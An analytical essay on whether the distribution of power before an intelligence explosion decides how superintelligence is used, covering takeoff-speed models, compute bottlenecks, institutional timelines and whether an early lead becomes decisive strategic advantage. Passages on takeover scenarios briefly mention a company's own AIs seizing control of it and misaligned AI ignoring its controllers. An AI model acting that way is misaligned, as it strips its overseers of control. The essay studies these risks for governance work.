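# Does the distribution of power at the start of an intelligence explosion determine its outcome?

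## The claim and how to measure it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds itself up. The end point is usually taken to be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in months or less, which is too short for elections, treaty negotiations and ordinary lawmaking to finish. A slow takeoff takes years or decades.

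Much of the worry about superintelligence concerns alignment. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its controller intends, whether or not that is good. The controller is the person, company, state or coalition whose instructions the AI follows. An aligned superintelligence controlled by a tyrant would serve the tyrant. So even if engineers solve alignment completely, there is still the political question of who will give the instructions and what they will ask for.

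One possible answer is that the distribution of power at the start of an intelligence explosion largely determines its outcome. Power here includes who holds the computing hardware and the leading models, who has legal authority over them, who commands armed force, and whose ideas carry weight. Stein-Perlman (2021) gives a strong version of this answer in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, posted on the discussion forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 August 2021. "X-risk" means existential risk, which in this literature includes the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value, as well as extinction. According to the post, the organizations and ideas with power just before superintelligence will determine how people use it, so good use will already look either very likely or very unlikely when a fast takeoff begins.

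### The argument and its exceptions

The post starts from three conditions for a great future: someone creates superintelligence, it does what its controller wants, and what the controller wants is great. Stein-Perlman calls the third condition the governance problem. In the post, governance success means that the controller uses aligned superintelligence near-optimally, a much higher standard than peace and plenty.

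According to the post, events before superintelligence can shape how it is used, even though people will presumably choose the use once the system exists. Their first choice need not be final, because a controller can begin by deciding how to decide. But earlier events affect what kind of agent becomes the controller, which options that agent regards as possible, legitimate or reckless, and which formal and informal constraints bind it. The post's example is an "AI constitution", a set of rules for using powerful AI, written in advance. Such a document might bind the controller legally, or it might only carry political and psychological weight. Either way, a badly designed one could hold a later controller to plans that it has come to dislike.

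In this argument, the outcome depends heavily on which ideas are prevalent when the race to superintelligence ends, so the same winner could lead to different outcomes. Stein-Perlman wrote that it would make no major difference to the odds of near-optimal use whether Google, the United States or North Korea developed superintelligence, because at the time none of them wanted what was optimal. It would make a difference if, for instance, respectable opinion had come to regard a long period of reflection as the proper first step.

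The argument also concerns whether the world afterward is unipolar, with one dominant power, or multipolar, with several powers of comparable strength. In a unipolar world the dominant power may become a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent or organization that makes the decisions for the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) explains that a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic containing many groups with conflicting goals, or a sufficiently powerful machine.

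A singleton could grow out of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, whether or not the holder tries. How large a lead that takes depends on circumstances. The forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Three months means little in an industry that improves slowly, but it could span most of a fast takeoff.

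Stein-Perlman gives the exceptions in a footnote. The outcome would be more uncertain if the controller did not make decisions predictably, as with a group of states with different goals or an international organization without a clear mandate for using superintelligence. It would also be more uncertain if the result were multipolar, which could happen if takeoff is slow and crosses no sharp threshold, or if superintelligence does not enable anyone to form a singleton.

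These exceptions appear in a footnote, but they narrow the claim substantially. According to the post, the controller is likely to be a state, a group of states or a new international organization, and it gives two of these as examples of controllers that might be hard to predict. A democratic singleton could be hard to predict for the same reason. In its pure form, the claim covers a fast takeoff that ends with one dominant controller whose way of making decisions is already settled, so its scope depends on how often those conditions occur together.

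Both forum copies of the post now open with the words "No longer endorsed", without explanation, so it is unclear which part the author withdrew. The philosopher William MacAskill comes close to the same idea by a different argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. MacAskill argues that the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology to entrench power permanently, because a group that can secure its position for ten years can use those years to secure the next twenty.

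### Where governance sits in the larger sum

A footnote to the post also gives a rough formula:

P(win) = P(survival until powerful AI) × P(alignment) × P(great use)

"Win" means a near-optimal future, and "great use" means near-optimal use. The factors can be multiplied only if each is conditional on the ones before it, so alignment is conditional on survival, and great use is conditional on both. According to the claim about early determination, which concerns only the last factor, P(great use) will be near 0 or near 1 at the start of a fast takeoff.

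An observer could be nearly certain how the controller would use an aligned superintelligence and still be unsure of the chance of a win, because they may not know whether anyone will get to use one. Take some invented numbers, with survival at 90% and alignment at 50%. If great use is at 95%, the chance of a win is about 43%, because alignment is still in doubt. If great use is at 5%, the chance of a win is about 2%, and no progress on alignment could raise it above 5%. A low probability of great use therefore limits the chance of a win, even though a high probability isn't enough to make a win likely.

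### Determined early, predictable early, worth acting on early

The post moves quickly between three claims: that early events determine the outcome, that an observer can predict the outcome early, and that people should therefore put their effort in early. In ordinary cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose a lottery company prints the winning number on Monday, locks it in a safe, and opens the safe on Friday. Monday's printing determines the result, but no outsider can predict it, and nothing a ticket holder does, on Monday or any other day, improves the odds.

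Suppose a chess grandmaster plays a beginner. Any spectator can predict the winner before the first move, but the result is not determined until the moves are played, and a grandmaster who walks out halfway through will lose. The easy prediction also doesn't give the grandmaster a reason to spend the week before the game preparing.

Finally, people may need to prepare for an outcome before anything has determined it. For example, a town trains its fire brigade in spring because it can't do so while a house is burning. Whether a particular house burns down in August still depends on things that nobody can predict in spring and that aren't yet settled, such as the weather, a dropped cigarette and who happens to smell smoke.

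Each case has a counterpart in the debate about AI. The closest to the locked safe is the point of no return described in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo writes about unaligned AI, but his reasoning applies here too. He argues that the date that matters is the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much, and that this might happen years before visible milestones such as a doubling of world output in four years. In one of his scenarios, tools for mass persuasion split the public into entrenched factions that can no longer take the danger seriously. Nothing conspicuous need happen on that day, and there may be no single day if influence declines gradually. An outcome could therefore be settled early while observers were still watching the wrong indicators.

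The chess game corresponds to a controller whose intentions are well known but who is completely free to change them. An observer may confidently forecast what such a controller will do, but anyone who hopes to change the controller's mind needs to know what the controller could do, which the forecast doesn't cover. The fire brigade corresponds to institutions that take a long time to build. Governments might need years to agree on joint oversight of a superintelligence project, and the agreement might matter only in the few months of the explosion, in a crisis that nobody had foreseen when they signed it.

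So the advice to act early needs support of its own. Stein-Perlman supplies some by listing things that people can influence beforehand: ideas about what to do with powerful AI, constraints on research, the level of international cooperation, and the content of any AI constitution. Anyone who follows the advice must still know which changes would be improvements, and believe that the same effort would not achieve more later, when people understand the technology better. And if today's distribution of power has already settled the outcome, it is too late to change it.

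### A scale for "mostly"

Stein-Perlman writes that the result will be "mostly determined" before the explosion, but gives no number for "mostly". The scale that follows is an illustration that Stein-Perlman did not propose.

Treat good use as a yes-or-no event to which an observer gives a credence *p*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The variance of such an event is *p*(1 − *p*). It is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the observer is certain either way. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same quantity as their measure of uncertainty. They show that when someone updates beliefs by the rules of probability, the squared movement of those beliefs equals, on average, the reduction in uncertainty. One can therefore ask what share of the original variance the observer expects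 to have disappeared by a date *t*:

share resolved by *t* = 1 − (expected variance remaining at *t*) ÷ (variance at the outset)

A credence of 50% has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it moves to either 90% or 10% by the start of the takeoff, with equal chances, the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases. The variance has fallen by 0.16, which is 64% of the original 0.25. This reduction equals the square of the movement, 0.4 × 0.4, as Augenblick and Rabin's result requires. If the credence moves only to 60% or 40%, the remaining variance is 0.24, so the reduction is 0.01, or 4% of the original.

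| Credence at the start of takeoff (from a prior of 50%) | Share of variance resolved |
|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 4% |
| 75% or 25% | 25% |
| 85% or 15% | 49% |
| 90% or 10% | 64% |
| 95% or 5% | 81% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% |

"Mostly determined" then means that the starting distribution of power accounts for more than half of the variance in the outcome. Starting from 50%, an observer's credence would have to move above roughly 85% or below roughly 15%. This is a demanding standard, because an observer who only reaches 75% on seeing who leads the race has still learned something most people would call important, yet three quarters of the variance remains.

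The share is an average over all possible starting situations, as a coin example from Augenblick and Rabin illustrates. Someone bets on two heads in two tosses, so the credence begins at 25% and the variance at 3/16. The first toss moves the credence to 50% if it lands heads and to 0% if it lands tails, and the expected variance afterwards is 2/16. The first toss therefore resolves only a third of the variance on average, although it settles the bet half the time. Similarly, some distributions of power might guarantee good use or rule it out (as a sadistic dictator with undisputed control might), even if the start of the explosion leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved on average.

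The share resolved also depends on the prior. Suppose an observer has always given near-optimal use a 5% chance, and still gives it 5% at the start of the takeoff, whoever is in the lead. This matches the post's prediction that good use will look very unlikely, but the share resolved is zero. The case is not far-fetched, given the remark about Google, the United States and North Korea. If every plausible controller would fall short, the outcome is easy to predict, but the distribution of power has not determined it. The claim holds in an interesting form only if different distributions produce different forecasts. They would for an observer who starts at 20% and expects to end up at either 80% (one time in five) or 5% (four times in five), and the share resolved would be about 56%.

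The share of variance resolved also depends heavily on how much the observer knows. An observer who knows every fact that exists on the date, including sealed orders and private intentions, will have resolved at least as much variance as one who has only read the newspapers, since extra information cannot leave a rational observer less certain on average. The fully informed observer's share is the closest this scale comes to measuring how far the outcome is determined, and the newspaper reader's share measures how predictable it is in practice. Neither share measures whether anyone could still change the result, so the chess problem remains.

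Real observers also fall short of the ideal. In records from more than three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty warranted. If commentators at the start of an intelligence explosion said good use was almost certain or almost hopeless, their confidence would be weak evidence that the matter was settled.

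In Forethought's essay, MacAskill uses variance to address a related question. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. A third is well short of most of the variance, but his figure concerns the total value of the future, not a yes-or-no test of near-optimal use. He is also not confident that the events that would reduce the variance will happen. A person could therefore accept his estimate and still think that an intelligence explosion, if it happened, would begin with its outcome largely settled.

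### What has to be true

Five links connect a distribution of power to a predictable use of superintelligence. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The links are surely not independent, so this figure is not an estimate, but it shows how a claim can be doubtful even when each step is plausible.

1. The takeoff leaves too little time for new decisions, new coalitions or new institutions to alter who holds power and what they believe.
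2. An early lead grows into dominance. If followers catch up, or steal or buy what the leader has, the result is multipolar, which is one of the post's own exceptions.
3. The people who appear to be in charge at the start really do command the systems. An insider could break this link by seizing control, and a government could break it by taking over a company. Misaligned AI would break it too, since then the AI would not reliably follow anybody's instructions.
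4. The controller's aims and its way of making decisions, as an observer can know them beforehand, predict what it will do with powers that no one has ever held.
5. The first settlement lasts. That requires something like lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it. Without it, later generations could reverse whatever the first controller chose.

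## How much time a fast takeoff leaves for decisions

The first link requires that a takeoff leave too little time to change who holds power. Whether it does depends on how quickly research speeds up once AI is doing it.

### How the loop speeds up

Let *A* stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with the best available algorithms. *R* is research effort, *g* is the growth rate of *A*, and *k* is a constant:

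g = k × Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and wait for the same machines. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. While humans do the research, the effort *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them, and rising difficulty slows progress.

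If AI takes over the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. If *a* is greater than *b*, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If *a* is smaller, growth slows even though AI is doing all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but in this model that happens only if *a* is greater than *b*.

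Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes three months and each later one takes 80% as long, which requires *a* to exceed *b* by about 0.32. The second doubling then takes 2.4 months, the third 1.9, and ten of them take

3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 13.4 months

At constant speed, the ten doublings would take 30 months. Either way, software improves about a thousandfold. If the doublings keep getting faster, their total time never exceeds 15 months, however many are added, so the formula makes *A* infinite at 15 months. In reality, growth would hit some limit before then.

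The time is also very unevenly spread. The first five doublings take about ten months and the last five a little over three, with the tenth lasting only 12 days. A government that spent ten months studying the problem would have watched software improve 32-fold, and it would then see another 32-fold improvement in about a third of the time. (A rival one month behind would trail by a third of a doubling at the start and by about two at the end.)

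### How strong the loop is

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply numbers to such a model. They imagine a company with a fixed stock of computing power, or compute, whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Their median values are 0.3 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 26 months. Progress therefore accelerates much more slowly under their central estimate than in the 80% example.

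Most of the speed in their model comes from the jump at the start. They estimate that software progress would immediately become about eight times faster than its recent pace, with a range from two to 32. Since they put the recent doubling time at three months, the first doubling after the jump would take about 11 days, and ten doublings would take a little over three months.

Ten software doublings might not take AI all the way to superintelligence, though. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and extra compute the other half, so ten software doublings equal about 15 months of ordinary progress. They therefore state their results in years of ordinary progress and note, for scale, that three such years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

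| Ordinary AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These estimates apply only after full automation. They don't include time to understand the new systems, test them or take legal advice, so the people in charge could make the process slower than in the table. But a company that kept adding chips would go faster.

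Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which Davidson and Houlden call *r*. They began with a measured value of 1.4 for image-recognition software and doubled it, because more efficient training also yields more capable models. They then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because their imagined company gets no new compute, to 1.7 because its researchers can't get the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation arrives. The last cut, of 0.5, is more than twice the 0.2 by which the final estimate exceeds 1. Their full range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and on that evidence I would not be very confident that *r* is above 1 or below it.

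In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, even though today's systems do only part of the research. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1 for this to happen. The first is the return to research effort, which corresponds to *a* divided by *b*. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and the third is how much an improvement in algorithms adds to capability.

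Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On that scale the third quantity is about 6.5, so a one-point gain has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that its model Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they also think the productivity gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

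The two estimates are compatible, since one is for full automation and the other is for the present. A return of exactly 1 would put a fully automated loop on the boundary between speeding up and fading, while Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 puts it slightly above. The two papers measure software differently, so the gap between the numbers means little. Both are close enough to the boundary that a modest error could change which outcome to expect.

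### Chips, training runs and laboratories

The main objection to a rapid explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would mostly wait. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the economists' version of this argument with a standard production function. If compute *C* and labour *L* have equal weight, the pace of progress is

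(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input needs the other, so even unlimited labour can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 30 times the current pace. A year of software progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days, which is too short for a parliament to respond. At ρ = −1, the same formula gives a ceiling of twice the current pace, and political decisions could probably keep up.

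So the value of ρ matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports a simpler correction. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for only a third, the returns that matter for the loop shrink about threefold, to below 1. The piece proposes experiments that could settle the question, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

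Training also causes delay, because each new generation of models can take months to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their results barely changed.

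AI may also speed up only some of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and stays there until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They also think AI will probably advance first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics. An explosion limited to those tasks would leave more time before anyone had full superintelligence.

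Outside software, experiments take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but every test took a fixed time. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were digital and 902 when they were physical. That gap mostly reflects the assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one, and Luuk offers the simulation as an illustration.

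Physical testing can be slow, whether or not the simulation is right. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. But Luuk grants that purely digital trial and error can run fast, and most AI research is digital. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect superintelligent software to arrive more slowly. It suggests instead that new weapons, medicines and factories would come months or years after the software, which would give other people some time to respond.

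### The clocks of institutions

If the window is about a year, as in the worked example, it is too short for most of the procedures societies use to change their rulers or rules.

| Process | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN General Assembly called for it in December 1961; signing began in July 1968; in force from March 1970 | over 8 years |
| US presidential term | January 2025 to January 2029 | 4 years |
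| EU AI Act | Commission proposal in April 2021; in force from August 2024 | over 3 years |
| Planned change of chief executive at Microsoft | Steve Ballmer announced his retirement in August 2013; Satya Nadella took over in February 2014 | about 5½ months |
| US pandemic relief law (CARES Act) | national emergency on 13 March 2020; signature on 27 March | 2 weeks |
| Removal and return of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive | 17 to 21 November 2023 | under a week |

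If work on a treaty or a major AI law began with the takeoff, it would finish after the takeoff had ended. An election might happen to fall during the takeoff. A search for a new chief executive that took as long as Microsoft's would last through the first two doublings in the worked example.

The last two rows show that decisions can also be fast. People who already have the authority to act can do so in days, and a frightened legislature can pass a major law in two weeks. The final stage of treaty negotiations is sometimes quick too. American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow within two weeks in July 1963, although their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. A short takeoff is therefore much more likely to prevent new agreements between parties who start far apart than to prevent decisions by a president, a board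 or a general.

Those quick decisions might be worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the scientific and political history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. In that decade, three months separate the launch of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

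MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people would not speed up along with technology, so they would have less time to respond to each development. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official schedules would not speed up by themselves either. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. At ten times the normal pace, that month would contain ten months' worth of new technology. AI advisers could help officials think faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a constraint.

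They think a century of progress in a decade is likely, which would be less abrupt than a fast takeoff. A decade is long enough for two US presidential elections and a law on the scale of the EU AI Act, though voters and lawmakers would struggle to keep up.

### When the clock starts

These comparisons all need a starting date. The models have one because they assume AI takes over research on a particular day, but real companies automate gradually. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that "full automation" could mean anything from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase in research labour. A weak definition puts the start of the explosion early, when progress is still slow, while a strong one puts it after much of the explosion has already happened.

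One proposed trigger is the date when AI does half of the labour in machine-learning research, but even that date could pass unnoticed. If AI took over half the tasks at negligible cost and the human researchers moved to the other half, effective labour would roughly double. With Davidson and Houlden's median exponent of 0.3 on labour, that doubling would speed up progress by only about 23%.

What counts as half is also unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a lower figure in its text, where Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into production. It adds that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code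 a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity remained unclear. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that is hard to interpret without the starting share.

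Anthropic passed the halfway mark some time ago when measured by lines of code, but in August it had not passed it on its measure of who leads the work. That second measure would reach half around February 2027 if it kept adding 25 points every six months, or around October 2026 if it kept multiplying at the same rate. These dates are not forecasts, but they show how close this trigger could be.

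AI doing a high share of the research would not prove that an explosion had begun, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. AI can take part in more and more research without the gains from one cycle making the next one easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which each system in a series must help to produce a successor that is better at making further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold would also be stricter, and by their rough calculation AI companies have not reached it. But the companies don't publish most of the data needed for a proper calculation, and growth could cross the threshold briefly and then fall back. Outsiders may therefore recognize the start only months later. In the worked example, 40% of the available time would be gone after a delay of 5.4 months, although only two of the ten doublings would have happened.

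The choice of start date also affects whether the outcome counts as "mostly determined before the explosion". Uncertainty about the outcome shrinks on average as time passes, so a late enough start date makes the claim true but leaves hardly any time between the start and the outcome. A fair test would have to fix the trigger in advance. The period before the explosion might last only weeks or months more if the trigger is half of research labour, but it could last for years if the trigger is a self-sustaining loop.

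## Whether an early lead grows into dominance

Even if a takeoff is too short for new treaties or new rulers, its early leader may not become dominant. The leading AI companies are weeks or months apart today, which is too small a gap for any of them to dominate the world. The starting distribution of power can determine the outcome only if the gap widens before followers close it, and widens in capabilities that win conflicts.

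How far an early lead must grow to bring dominance depends on what counts as a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sets a stricter test than usual, requiring the holder to have an effective response to every move its opponents could make. A country that outproduced all its rivals combined could still fail this test if it had no effective response to a single submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

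### A fixed delay and a growing gap

The simplest accelerating case is

A = 1 ÷ (T − t)

where *A* is again the level of AI software, *t* is the date in months, and *T* is the date on which the formula would make *A* infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly three months later. Then

leader's A ÷ follower's A = 1 + 3 ÷ (months left before the leader's T)

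| Months before the leader's T | Leader's software compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 times |
| 3 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 31 times |

The follower stays three months behind throughout. Its relative position worsens only because software grows by a larger factor in each three-month period than in the one before. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio between the leader's software and the follower's would stay constant. If both sides doubled their software every three months, the leader would always have twice as much as the follower.

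This curve is much steeper than the one Davidson and Houlden's median values imply. On those values, if the first doubling takes three months, a three-month lead grows from a factor of 2 to only about 2.6 over ten doublings. The jump they expect at full automation, to a doubling time of about 11 days, would widen the lead far more. A company that fully automated its research three months before its rival would complete about nine doublings in that time, and would be more than 500 times ahead when its rival did the same. At the low end of their range, where automation only doubles the pace, it would be about four times ahead. Both figures assume the follower stays a full three months behind while the pace of research rises.

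No real curve reaches *T*, and Takahashi gives some of the reasons. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. By Takahashi's figures, switches in computers of the late 2010s used about 3,500 times that minimum, so the room for improvement is large but finite. New kinds of hardware also need physical experiments, which take time.

When the leader hits a ceiling, the follower catches up. If the leader stops improving one month before *T*, when it is four times as far along as the follower, it will be three times as far along after one month and twice as far along after two, and the two will be level after three. The leader therefore has about three months to turn its better software into a lasting advantage. Takahashi also describes the possibility that an advantage gained by chance can become permanent if its holder makes it decisive before everyone else catches up.

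Takahashi also doubts that having a modest multiple of a rival's capacity is enough to win, because predicting what opponents will do gets harder very quickly as the number of relevant variables rises. If each extra variable doubles the work, a leader with 31 times the follower's capacity can handle only about five more variables. This is a good argument about contests that depend on predicting the opponent, but it is weaker where a single discovery gives one side a weapon that the other can't counter, because then a small lead at the right moment may be enough.

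### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the ability to dominate the world even in a gradual takeoff. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he thought a well-funded AI project could keep its discoveries secret long enough to hold one. He put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more if Christiano's slogan was right.

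The evidence for the historical premise is mostly about weapons. Kokotajlo pointed out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910, though he added that he was no historian. The premise looks weaker after 1945. The United States of 1990 had far better weapons than the Soviet Union of 1960, but in a war between them the Soviet Union might still have destroyed several American cities.

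He later withdrew a different step, the one about keeping the lead. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two measures of the lead: how many ideas the leader has that the follower lacks, and how far ahead the leader is in clock time.

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show the difference between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. In the model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to hoard or share them. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. If every project hoards everything, the leader's surplus of ideas keeps growing, but its lead in time stays the same. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

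But most projects also learn from everyone else. Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In the car comparison, a strong wind now provides most of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The lead may still grow slightly when measured in ideas, but it shrinks a lot when measured in time.

For example, if a leader has 30 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a little over three and a half months ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the 30 secrets give a lead of only 11 days. The leader would need 300 secrets to keep its original lead. Kokotajlo concludes that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to stay three years ahead through a gradual takeoff, almost as hard as stretching a three-year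 lead to 30 years during the 20th century.

A lead that shrinks in time can still represent more progress if progress speeds up enough. In the accelerating example, the leader keeps its 25% advantage if its lead shrinks from three months to about one week by the time it is a month from *T*. If the lead shrinks less than that, the leader pulls away. A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and he agreed that it might. So the retraction removes his argument for expecting dominance, but it doesn't show that dominance is unlikely.

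He also gave reasons to stay worried. A takeoff could last years and still be lopsided, and he thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, while doubting that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organizations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, without any war between them. (He usually also imagined that the company's own AIs had taken it over first.)

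Secrecy might also become easier, because once AIs do most of the research, few people would know anything that a foreign spy could buy. Kokotajlo expects leaks and espionage to speed up less than research does, but he is unsure whether that would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### How large the leads are now

Leads between individual models have become shorter. From February 2024 through June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 changes at the top of its Capabilities Index, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, while the longest lead since then is 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. In the accelerating example, a seven-week lead puts the leader about 13% ahead twelve months before *T* and at 2.6 times the follower's level one month before it.

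The seven-week figure only approximates the gap between companies. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Companies also sometimes overtook their own models, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini, so a company can lead for longer than any of its models does. However, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that leaders now change more often and by smaller margins, so taking the top position means less than it did.

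Other comparisons give somewhat longer leads. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones, or six months under a stricter test of what counts as catching up. It also estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

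All these figures may understate what the leaders have in private. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable systems. If the leader waits five months before releasing a model and its rival waits one, the leader's real advantage is four months longer than the gap between the release dates. Release dates can also overstate a lead, since the company that seems to be behind may be the one holding back. Public rankings could be least reliable when they matter most, because a leader that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to become more secretive.

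Withholding a model also keeps followers from learning from it. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US leads China by about 6.5 months. The estimated lead would be about 13 months without distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. On those figures, American companies could roughly double their country's lead by withholding their best models. The effect Kokotajlo compares to wind therefore operates between real competitors, and the leader has some control over its strength.

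Computing power is much more concentrated than model quality. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Newer figures suggest that the gap is widening. The American share of new AI computing power was about 72% from 2022 to June 2026, but 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's research. Over the whole period, China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

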